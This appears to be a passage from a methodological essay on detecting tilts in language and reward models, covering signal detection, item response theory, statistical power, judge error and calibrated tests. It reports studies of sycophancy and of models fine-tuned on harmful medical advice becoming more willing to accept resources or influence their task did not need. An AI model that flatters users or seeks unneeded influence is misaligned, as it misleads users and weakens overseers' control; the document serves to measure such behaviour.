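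Raising the temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether this shifts only the threshold and found that it shifted both the threshold and the measured sensitivity, partly because a different temperature produces different answers. That study used the faulty scorer, but it is still safest to compare models at the same temperature.

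A single $d'$ and $c$ also describe a model accurately only if it applies the same threshold to all claims. Suppose a model with a $d'$ of 2 leans strongly towards agreement on politics ($c$ of −1) and equally strongly against it on arithmetic ($c$ of +1). If the test mixes the two topics evenly, the model accepts 74% of true claims and 26% of false ones. The tester will calculate a $d'$ of 1.3 and a $c$ of 0, and conclude that the model is unbiased but not very able. Calculating $d'$ and $c$ separately for each topic would reveal both leans.

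Small tests have a further problem because $z$ is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of true claims, and does the same for false alarms and false claims. A model that accepts all 50 true claims in one test then has an adjusted hit rate of 99.0%, and a model that accepts all 500 in a larger test has 99.9%. Their $z$ values are 2.3 and 3.1, so when hit rates are near 100%, part of a difference in $d'$ may come from the size of the test.

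### A test that calculates the evidence

Values of $c$ from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because each benchmark has its own mix of clear and doubtful cases. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tried to solve this by calculating how strongly each question supports the answer Yes. Their questions describe a physical situation, such as a very dry room, and ask whether using a certain tool would be a wise choice. The evidence score is how much closer the tool brings the situation to its goal:

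$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + \delta\mu|$$

Here $v$ is the current state, with 0 as the goal, and the tool's effect has direction $\delta$ (+1 or −1) and size $\mu$ (from 1 to 3). A very dry room has a $v$ of −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to 0, which scores +2, while an industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 takes it to −5, which scores −3. In a dangerously wet room, where $v$ is 3, the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. The correct answer is Yes if the score is above zero. Both rooms require the same knowledge of the tools, so a model that knows the tools but ignores the room can't do well.

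Language models described what each tool does, and the rule then determined every answer. The main set has 1,880 questions, with as many Yes as No answers for each situation. For each of 44 open models, the researchers fitted a curve to how often it answered Yes:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\Delta U - \tau)}}$$

The slope $a$ measures sensitivity, and $\tau$ is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. A positive $\tau$ means the model outputs Yes less often than it should.

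Within most model families, $a$ increased with size, for example from 0.34 for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 0.58 for the one with 32 billion. It also correlated with $d'$ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act (correlations of about 0.7), which suggests that it measures ability. Size didn't determine the threshold, however, as two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models for which the researchers could estimate the threshold well with reasoning turned off, 18 leaned towards No.

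The researchers then moved the threshold on purpose by altering a model's internal activity so that it said Yes more often, and training the original model to copy the altered one. In Qwen3-8B this moved $\tau$ from +2.33 to −2.11, from much too cautious to much too ready to act, while $a$ rose only from 0.47 to 0.55 and accuracy from 60% to 64%. Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any of the four models treated this way, though a modest change remains possible in two of them. Training on the correct answers instead raised Qwen3-8B's $a$ to 1.09 and its accuracy to 78%, and brought $\tau$ close to zero.

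The evidence score added little information beyond whether a use was harmful or helpful. The median model answered Yes to between 13% and 17% of harmful uses and between 43% and 52% of helpful ones, regardless of how harmful or helpful they were. A simple step function predicted the answers about as well as the fitted curve. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers never reached 50%, so $\tau$ describes the fitted curve rather than the model's behavior. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and rank of $\tau$.

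Comparing $\tau$ between models of different ability can also mislead, because $\tau$ in this study was almost exactly proportional to $c/d'$. If two models both had a $c$ of 0.3, the one with a $d'$ of 1 would have a $\tau$ of about 0.9 and the one with a $d'$ of 0.5 would have a $\tau$ of about 1.8, so the weaker model would seem to have twice the lean.

The lean measured on these questions didn't consistently predict the lean on other benchmarks. The correlation with $c$ was near zero on three of them and depended on three models on the fourth. A tester interested in agreement with users therefore has to measure it on user claims.

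### Agreement or a habit of saying yes

The criterion reflects anything that makes a model give one answer more often, including a preference for the word itself. To separate that preference from the threshold for acting, Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reverse, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that No meant acting. If $\tau_d$ is the threshold for acting and $b$ is the preference for No, the original wording gives $\tau_d + b$ and the reversed wording gives $\tau_d - b$, so $\tau_d$ is half their sum and $b$ is half their difference. In 4 of the 16 models tested, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for No. The other 12 were still cautious with that preference removed.

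Psychologists use the same method in questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire with opposing statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. People mostly answered this way, but models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with the other. A preference for one end of the scale accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of those between people. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so sycophancy can't easily explain the result.

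On the price question, a tester could have the user say "I think the price is back where it started" and end with either "Am I right?" or "Am I wrong?". A bias toward agreeing with the user will produce "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, while a bias toward the word "yes" will produce "yes" to both.

Such habits can determine a whole test result. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions. In one set of logic puzzles, BgGPT correctly answered all 122 puzzles whose answer was Yes and none of the 128 whose answer was No. Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Both scored about 50% and had a $d'$ of about zero, but they leaned as far as possible in opposite directions.

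Across the full set, two models differed by only 14 correct answers. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of which answer was correct, one fell from 396th place to 814th and the other rose from 344th to 97th. The new ranking may not be fairer. In a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar correction made the ranking agree less with the one obtained by scoring the text of the options instead of their letters. The estimated effect can include real differences in content between questions with different correct answers, so the correction may also remove some real differences in ability.

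### Questions of different difficulty

Signal detection theory puts all true claims in one group and all false ones in another. Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exams, gives each question its own difficulty. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the model taking the test and $b$ is the difficulty of the question. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, with ability and difficulty in place of the two answers' scores. Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models got which questions right.

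They can then look for differential item functioning (DIF). In *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) define a question as showing DIF if members of different groups have different chances of answering it correctly even when their ability is the same. One group doing worse overall isn't DIF, since that group may simply be less able. In a test for feedback bias, the groups could be models before and after preference training, or the same models answering two versions of a question, with and without the user's opinion.

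The traditional method matches test-takers on their total score and compares the groups question by question. It can find a few biased questions in a sound test, but it fails if every question is biased by the same amount. Suppose the user's wrong opinion lowers the log odds of a correct answer by $t$ on every question. If $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is a question's difficulty, the log odds become $\theta - (b + t)$. This equals $(\theta - t) - b$, so the results are identical to those of a less able model on a neutral test. With $t$ equal to 1, a model with an ability of 2 gets the same scores as a neutral model with an ability of 1. Matching on total score pairs these two models, so no question shows a difference between them, and collecting more data doesn't help.

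Comparisons need anchors, which are questions that the tilt doesn't affect. Choosing the wrong anchors can create false findings. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions whose true shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If a tester uses the last question as the anchor, the shifts appear to be −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, so the most biased question is the only one that looks unbiased. Assuming that most questions are unbiased would give the right answer here. But if three of the five had a shift of 0.8 and two had none, the same assumption would make the two unbiased questions look biased.

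When the user's opinion is the suspected cause, neutral versions of the same questions can provide the missing reference. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this idea for translated questions. It assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language, so subtracting one version's log odds from another's cancels the difficulty. Similarly, subtracting the neutral version's log odds from those of the version with an opinion gives the opinion's full effect, even if that effect is the same on every question.

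That effect may still combine a lean with a loss of ability, for instance because the longer prompt is distracting. Separating the two requires a user who is right on some questions and wrong on others. Suppose a model is right 73% of the time on neutral questions. It is still right 73% of the time when the user suggests the correct answer, but only 38% of the time when the user suggests a wrong one, so a test with only correct suggestions would show no effect. The log odds of a correct answer have changed by 0 and −1.5. If a lean helps in the first case exactly as much as it hurts in the second, half the sum (−0.75) is the change in ability and half the difference (0.75) is the lean.

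### DIF in language models

In 2025, the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* described the use of DIF to compare model families as nascent. Several DIF studies from 2026 compare languages, developers and model families rather than models before and after preference training, but they show how much the results depend on the way researchers estimate ability.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models on translated mathematics and knowledge questions. On the mathematics questions, difficulty rankings had an average correlation of 0.50 between pairs of languages, ranging from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. To look for DIF relative to English, they used the quarter of questions with the most stable rankings as anchors. They conclude that the instability comes from particular questions and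 not from the language as a whole. However, if every question got harder in a language, the rankings could stay the same and the anchors would remove the shared shift, so this method can't show whether there was one.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behavior from models. They used an item response model to estimate each of 81 models' general tendency to refuse, sorted the models into three bands by that estimate, and compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's within each band. Thirteen of the 398 prompts showed a difference. When they estimated separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one prompt showed a difference.

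The first result may have come from adding up different kinds of behaviour. A model that refuses dangerous requests but reproduces song lyrics can have the same total as one that does the opposite. But the narrower estimates come from the same prompts the researchers were testing, so they could also have absorbed real differences between the developers, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and models from one developer share training methods, so their results aren't independent.

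A larger study, Zheng and Yang's *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), compared families such as Llama and Qwen on five benchmarks. It allowed for 8 to 128 dimensions of ability, estimated without using the family names. It then scored models from other developers on only the half of the questions with the least DIF. Overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the cross-family pairs that had scored within one percentage point of each other switched places. This was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random halves of similar composition. No family gained consistently, so there was no sign of a general bias towards one.

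Allowing for many kinds of ability reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a bias. If models differ in how readily they agree with users, one of the estimated abilities may capture that difference, and the adjustment would then remove it. Estimating ability only from neutral questions avoids this.

### Where difficulty estimates come from

To compare a model's errors on equally hard questions, a tester needs a measure of difficulty, which usually comes from how often other models succeed. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, estimated difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to the results of 497 agents (language models with the software through which they act) on 5,230 tasks. They point out that these estimates can also reflect how strictly a task is marked, how familiar it is, and whether it can be completed at all.

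They also tried to predict difficulty in advance, using features such as how uncertain a language model was at each step of a written analysis of the task. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with the estimated difficulties when the predictor had learned from similar tasks, and 0.225 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Correlations this size are useful for designing a benchmark but too weak for matching questions in a test of bias, since much of the difference in difficulty left after matching could be mistaken for a tilt. The predictions look better when measured by the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. However, stronger agents succeed more often on any task, so this chance was 71.5% even when every task had the same predicted difficulty.

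Using other models' success rates to measure a question's difficulty is circular if those models learned from similar feedback. Suppose 70% of models would answer a question correctly without any tilt, but a shared tilt lowers the log odds by 1, so only 46% do. The tester will then overestimate the question's difficulty. A new model with the same tilt will look normal for that difficulty, and a model without it will look unusually able. Predicting difficulty in advance doesn't solve this, because the predictor learns from the same success rates.

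When the bias is agreement with users, the simplest remedy is to measure difficulty on prompts that contain no opinion. This doesn't work for a bias that affects every answer, such as a preference for confident statements. Difficulty could instead be measured with base models, which have had no preference training, but they may fail because they don't follow the question format, and their training text contains the same popular misconceptions. Human success rates are independent of the models' training, but people and models find different questions hard. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models' success rates differ systematically from people's and attributes this to training. A rule like the one for humidifiers needs no test-takers, but few questions that users ask are simple enough for one.

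## How many test items a tilt takes to show

Even a well-designed comparison can be too small to show a tilt. Suppose a reward model scores 100 counterfactual pairs, each with a short answer and a longer version of it, and gives the longer version the higher score in 60. The standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100}$, or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50% to 70%, so the reward model may favour length strongly or hardly at all.

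A tester can work out in advance whether a test is large enough by calculating its power, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a test of a given size detects with a stated power, usually 80%. The table shows how many pairs a tester needs to tell a preference from an even split with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no preference.

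| True preference for the longer version | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

Detecting a tilt half as large takes four times as many pairs. With 100 pairs, the minimum detectable effect is about 14 points. If the true rate is 55%, a test of that size will detect the tilt only about one time in seven.

Even tilts this small can matter, because strong optimization can turn a 53% preference in the labels into a large change in behaviour, as an earlier section showed.

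### Where the noise comes from

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for comparing two average scores, A and B, on the same $n$ questions. They could come from two models, or from one model with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. The minimum detectable effect is:

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

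The first factor depends on the error rates the tester accepts. It is 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power.

The term $\omega^2$ describes how much the true difference between A and B varies from question to question. A user's opinion might lower a model's chance of a correct answer by 40 points on one question and not at all on another, so the average depends on which questions the tester happened to choose. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are a question's true scores, averaged over endless attempts, then:

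$$\omega^2 = \text{Var}(x_A) + \text{Var}(x_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)$$

The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the score on a single question varies when the model answers it again. Averaging $K$ answers to each question divides this part of the noise by $K$.

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the counterfactual test has no noise of this second kind. Each pair counts as 1 or 0, which gives a variance of about 0.25 when the preference is nearly even. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split therefore takes $2.8^2 \times 0.25 / 0.05^2$ pairs, or about 780.

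For a model that writes answers, Miller works through an example with 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty, where the two sets of true scores have a correlation of 0.5. The minimum detectable effect is 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 points with ten. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5, having set $\omega^2$ to 1/9, but the stated variances and correlation give 1/12.)

### Reading published tests

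When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people, they had about 90 usable pairs for each feature. That is enough to detect a gap of about 20 points for a single reward model whose choices are unrelated to people's, so the 26-point gap on length is convincing. They would probably have missed a 10-point gap on sycophancy.

When a test compares models with people, the human sample can be too small to detect an effect the size of the models'. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had language models fill in questionnaires as if they were particular employees, and changed one detail of the employee at a time. Their human sample of 263 people was large enough to detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations in the typical comparison between groups, but changing the employee's gender moved the models' answers by only 0.06 standard deviations.

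Comparing two measured rates takes more data than comparing one rate with a fixed 50%, because both rates are noisy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares models reached through a programming interface with the same models in their chat interfaces. By its planning calculation, the study needed 796 observations in each condition to distinguish 57% from 50%. Distinguishing 57% from a fixed 50% would take about 400 in total. The calculation was only approximate, because it assumed independent observations and the study asked the same questions repeatedly.

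*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) used 200 observations per group for each of six models. That is enough to detect a rise from 50% to about 64%, or from 5% to about 13%. Sycophancy rose by 12.8 percentage points in the pooled data from all six models, and the pooled test had ample power. The tests of individual models had only 42 to 80% power, so the study is better evidence of an average increase than of which models are affected.

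These calculations all concern an average tilt, which may be tiny if a strong bias affects only a few prompts. The next section covers how many labels it takes to find those prompts.

### Pairing and repeated answers

Asking both versions of the same question often reduces the amount of data a tester needs more than any other change. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with the user's opinion and 1,000 different questions without it, and gets about 70% right. The variance in the formula is 0.42, and the minimum detectable effect is 5.7 points. If the tester instead asks the same 1,000 questions both ways, and the opinion changes whether the answer is right on 10% of them, the variance is about 0.10 and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points.

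How often the two versions disagree therefore matters more than how hard the questions are. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured the rate of disagreement in 1,707 comparisons, most of them between a model and a compressed copy. On GPQA, a hard science benchmark, the typical copy switched between right and wrong on 4.8% of questions. On the easier MMLU, it switched on 14.0%, so a test needed nearly three times as many questions for the same precision. Across all comparisons, pairing cut the number of questions needed by a factor of about four. The saving will be smaller in a sycophancy test where an objection changes many answers in both directions.

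Averaging several answers to each question reduces the remaining noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between models that solve about half the problems must be about 11 points to reach statistical significance without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points if the tester also averages many answers to each question. For an 80% chance of reaching significance (80% power), the true difference must be about 1.4 times these thresholds.

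If new questions are as easy to get as new answers, however, new questions are better. With a fixed total of $B$ answers per condition, the variance in the formula becomes $(K\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/B$, which grows with $K$. Repeats are useful mainly when good questions are scarce, or when the tester wants to know how often a model gives way on a particular question.

Miller advises against removing randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can turn randomness in the answers into variance between questions. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, it is always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated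 answers can't reduce it.

### Paraphrases and multiple features

Writing six paraphrases of each question gives a tester six times as many prompts, but not six times as much information. If a group has $m$ paraphrases and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.4, this factor is 3, so 180 prompts provide only as much information as 60 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), described below, found factors of up to 3 with six paraphrases.

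Existing benchmarks also contain groups of related questions, which can make the usual standard error too small. Miller recalculated the standard errors for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and found that the correct value was about three times the usual one. For MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, the correct value was nearly twice the usual one. A tester can correct for this with a formula that accounts for the correlation within each group, or by resampling whole groups instead of single prompts.

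Testing many features also raises the risk of a false alarm. A tester who checks the 33 features imagined in the first section, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has an 82% chance of at least one if the tests are independent and no tilt exists. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold for each feature to 0.15% and raises the number of pairs needed to detect a 55% preference from 780 to about 1,600. Holm's method gives the same protection but loses slightly less power, because it relaxes the threshold after each feature that passes.

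A tester can instead search for features in one set of answers and test only the most promising one on fresh answers. That final test needs 780 pairs, since it checks a single feature chosen in advance.

### Comparing easy and hard items

The previous sections often depended on whether a tilt is larger on hard items than on easy ones. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as much data as detecting a single effect of the same size.

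Suppose a tester splits the pairs evenly into easy and hard. Each half has half the data, so the standard error of its preference rate is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the overall rate. Subtracting one half's rate from the other's multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2}$ again. The difference therefore has twice the standard error of the overall rate, and the tester needs four times as many pairs to measure it as precisely. Detecting an average tilt of 5 points takes about 780 pairs, whereas detecting that the tilt is 5 points larger on hard items takes about 3,100.

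Differences between effects are often smaller than the effects themselves. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that estimating a difference half the size of the main effect takes 16 times as much data as estimating the main effect. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, a trial planned around a treatment's overall effect is generally large enough to detect a difference between subgroups only if that difference is twice the overall effect.

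Testing easy and hard items separately and seeing which result is significant, a common shortcut, doesn't show whether the tilt differs between them. Suppose a reward model prefers the longer answer in 58% of 400 hard pairs and 54% of 400 easy pairs. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 4 points with a 95% interval from about −3 to +11, so the tilt may be equally large on both. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests that this mistake is one reason so many studies too small to compare two effects appear to succeed.

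### Why small tests exaggerate

If a small test finds a significant tilt, its estimate is probably too large. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give an example in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A survey of 100 people has over 80% power to detect this, while a survey of 25 has about 30%. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose the preferred system, so every survey of that size that correctly detects the preference overstates it.

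The exaggeration is worse for smaller tilts. If a reward model truly prefers the longer answer 55% of the time, a test with 100 pairs is significant only when the model picks the longer answer in at least 61 of them. The tilt then appears to be at least 11 points when it is really 5. If the true rate is only 51%, about a quarter of significant results will wrongly show a preference for the shorter answer.

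Choosing the largest result to follow up has a similar effect. In a preliminary study of seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found the largest fall in how often a model turned down extra resources or influence for itself, about 18 points. With a larger set of new questions, the fall was 12 points. Published estimates that come from small tests, or that report the largest tilt among many, are likely to shrink in the same way.

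### When a test finds nothing

"No significant tilt" can mean that there is no tilt or that the test was too small to show one. Suppose a reward model prefers the longer version in 52 of 100 pairs. That result isn't significant, but it is compatible with a true preference rate of 60%. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded a model for sycophancy and tested whether its confidence then matched its accuracy less well. The paper found no significant change on 1,000 items, and estimated that confirming an effect of the size it saw would take 5,000 to 10,000 items.

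An equivalence test addresses the problem by requiring evidence that any tilt is negligible. The tester first declares a margin, the largest tilt that would be too small to matter. The tester then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the tilt and declares equivalence if the whole interval lies inside the margin, which rules out a larger tilt in either direction. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the tester makes a separate claim about each side, with a 5% risk of error for each.

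With 52 preferences in 100 pairs, the 90% interval runs from about 44% to 60%, so the test can't establish that the rate lies within 5 points of an even split. If the same 52% came from 780 pairs, the interval would run from about 49% to 55%, just inside the allowed range of 45% to 55%.

A tester planning such a study needs about 860 pairs for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, assuming the true preference is exactly even. Singh's published sample sizes for equivalence tests are too small to give an 80% chance of passing. Singh's formula gives each side of the test an 80% chance of success, but both sides must succeed, and the chance of that is only 60%. Raising it to 80% takes about 39% more items. In Singh's tables, the typical number of questions needed to show that two models are within two points of each other would rise from 1,855 to about 2,570.

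Testers should choose a margin based on the effect a tilt could have. With a margin of 5 points, a reward model with a 53% preference would pass, though strong optimization could amplify that preference. To exclude it, the tester would need a margin below 3 points, and therefore at least 2,400 pairs. Researchers seldom state their margin explicitly. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance.

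*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data support instead of choosing one, so readers can apply their own standard. The study has over 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even trivial effects significant. A significant effect can be small enough to ignore. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had significantly different accuracy in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well inside the declared margin of 10.

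### Errors by the judge

The calculations so far treat every verdict as correct. Many tests use a language model to judge written answers, for example to decide whether an answer gave way to the user, and the judge's mistakes can affect both the result and how precise it appears.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much results depend on which language model acts as the judge. Three models rated 141 answers for safety. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. In this study and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so a realistic interval would be two to three times as wide.

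More data doesn't solve this problem, because the interval narrows while the error from using a single judge stays the same. In data from Chatbot Arena, Messing found that 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. Adding judges helps more. For the safety ratings, using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by about half.

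Such errors affect a test for a tilt less if the same judge rates both versions of an answer, because a judge that is equally strict with both makes the same errors on each, and they cancel. But they don't cancel if the judge responds to the feature that changed. For example, if preference training makes a model more polite and the judge tends to mistake politeness for agreement, the judge will report more sycophancy even if the model doesn't give in more often.

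A judge that misses some cases but raises no false alarms makes real differences look smaller. One of Kaplan's judges recognized 77% of known harmful answers and flagged no safe ones. With that judge, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.7, and a tester would need about 1.7 times as many items to detect it. Even simple scoring rules can affect results. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, the model's measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%.

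### A calibrated test

Kaplan's study shows how a tester can measure a test's precision instead of assuming it. The study concerns the examples chosen for fine-tuning (further training), not preference labels, but the method could be used for either.

Kaplan tested whether training on bad medical advice changes a model's behaviour elsewhere by fine-tuning two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions each. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training data ranged from none to all, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. The main test used 30 new questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model would decline resources or influence that its task didn't need. Another language model classified the replies. Kaplan defined drift as any change in the share of acceptable replies relative to the version trained only on correct advice.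 This comparison separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The first check compared each model with itself. Every version answered all the questions twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. The typical difference was about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. This check shows how noisy a test is, but it can't reveal a consistent error by the judge, because that would affect both sets equally.

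Kaplan broke the noise down by source. Randomness in the models' replies accounted for 73 to 96% of it, and inconsistency in the judge for 2 to 16%. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than making the judge more consistent. This is compatible with Messing's result, because Messing compared different judges, while Kaplan had one judge score the same replies twice.

The smallest drift the test could detect was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, 6.5 to 8 points when it didn't, and 8 to 11 points for Llama, which has no separate reasoning phase. The test was most precise where a model nearly always gave acceptable replies, because the results varied least there. In a second test of 35 harmful requests, without paraphrases, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

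The known amounts of harmful advice showed whether the test responded to a real change. The table gives the drift in percentage points, and negative numbers mean fewer acceptable replies.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning first | Qwen, answering directly | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
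| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model had already drifted by 30 points when 75% of the answers were harmful. Its measured internal activity had also moved 71% of the way to that of the fully harmful version.

In a separate experiment at the 75% share, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain.

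The drift was smaller with reasoning on partly because reasoning had already brought the model close to 100% acceptable replies, which left less room for differences to show. But this can't explain the whole reduction. If harmful training had shifted the log odds equally in both modes, the drift would have shrunk from 30 points to about 12 with reasoning on, not to 1.

The study also limits how large a missed change could be. At the 75% share with reasoning on, the 90% interval lay within 2.9 points of zero, and within 4.3 points for a second training run. These bounds are slightly too narrow, because Kaplan ran the versions on different servers, which could shift results by up to 3 points. At the 25% share with reasoning off, the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so the test could not confirm a drift or rule out one of 5 points.

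Calibrating a test with known doses doesn't guarantee that it will measure the same effect equally well elsewhere. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), from which Kaplan adapted the method, the test correctly detected and ranked two known losses of quality, but they were about twice as large as predicted. The new run used a different way of generating answers and added harder problems.

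A tester could calibrate a test for feedback bias by training models on copies of one preference dataset, switching a known share of the labels to favour the answer that agrees with the user. A later section describes experiments with planted biases of this kind. Kaplan's results suggest testing these models both with and without reasoning, since a model that answers the price question correctly after reasoning might still agree with the user when it has to reply immediately.

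## Finding the prompts and raters where the labels lean

An average can hide a strong lean that affects only a few prompts. Suppose raters choose the worse answer 60% of the time on one prompt in twenty and split evenly on the rest. Over the whole dataset, they choose the worse answer 50.5% of the time. A tester who collected labels only on the affected prompts would detect the lean much sooner, but would first have to find those prompts.

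### How much a flagger saves

Gaikwad (2025) models this situation in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*. A share $\alpha$ of prompts has biased labels, which depart from an even split by $\varepsilon$. Labels on all other prompts are coin flips. Gaikwad calls the biased prompts "hard", which refers only to their labels. The prompts themselves can be very easy to answer.

On the biased prompts, one of two answers is better, and the learner has to work out which from the labels. Choosing wrongly costs the learner an amount of value $\gamma$. Gaikwad proves that after drawing $n$ prompts, any learner's expected loss in the worse of the two cases is at least:

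$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\text{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how much one label on a biased prompt helps to tell the two cases apart.

A flagger is a procedure that marks prompts whose labels are likely to be biased. If a perfect flagger finds $T$ biased prompts and the learner decides by the majority of their labels, the expected loss is at most $\gamma e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average is far from its expected value.

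In the opening example, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. To reduce the expected loss to a hundredth of $\gamma$, the learner has to decide correctly 99% of the time. With a perfect flagger, this takes about 230 labels. Only one prompt in twenty is biased, so the flagger has to screen about 4,600 prompts to find that many. Without a flagger, the learner can only pool all the labels, which shrinks the lean from $\varepsilon$ to $\alpha\varepsilon$, or half a percentage point. The same guarantee then takes about 92,000 labels.

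Most flaggers will fall between these extremes. If a share $p$ of the flagged prompts is really biased, the lean among their labels is $p\varepsilon$, and the number of labels needed grows with $1/p^2$. The table assumes the flagger catches every biased prompt. Its figures are calculated from the model and don't appear in the paper.

| Share of flagged prompts that are biased | Labels needed | Prompts drawn |
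|---|---|---|
| 100% | 230 | 4,600 |
| 50% | 920 | 9,200 |
| 25% | 3,700 | 18,400 |
| 10% | 23,000 | 46,000 |
| 5% (no flagger) | 92,000 | 92,000 |

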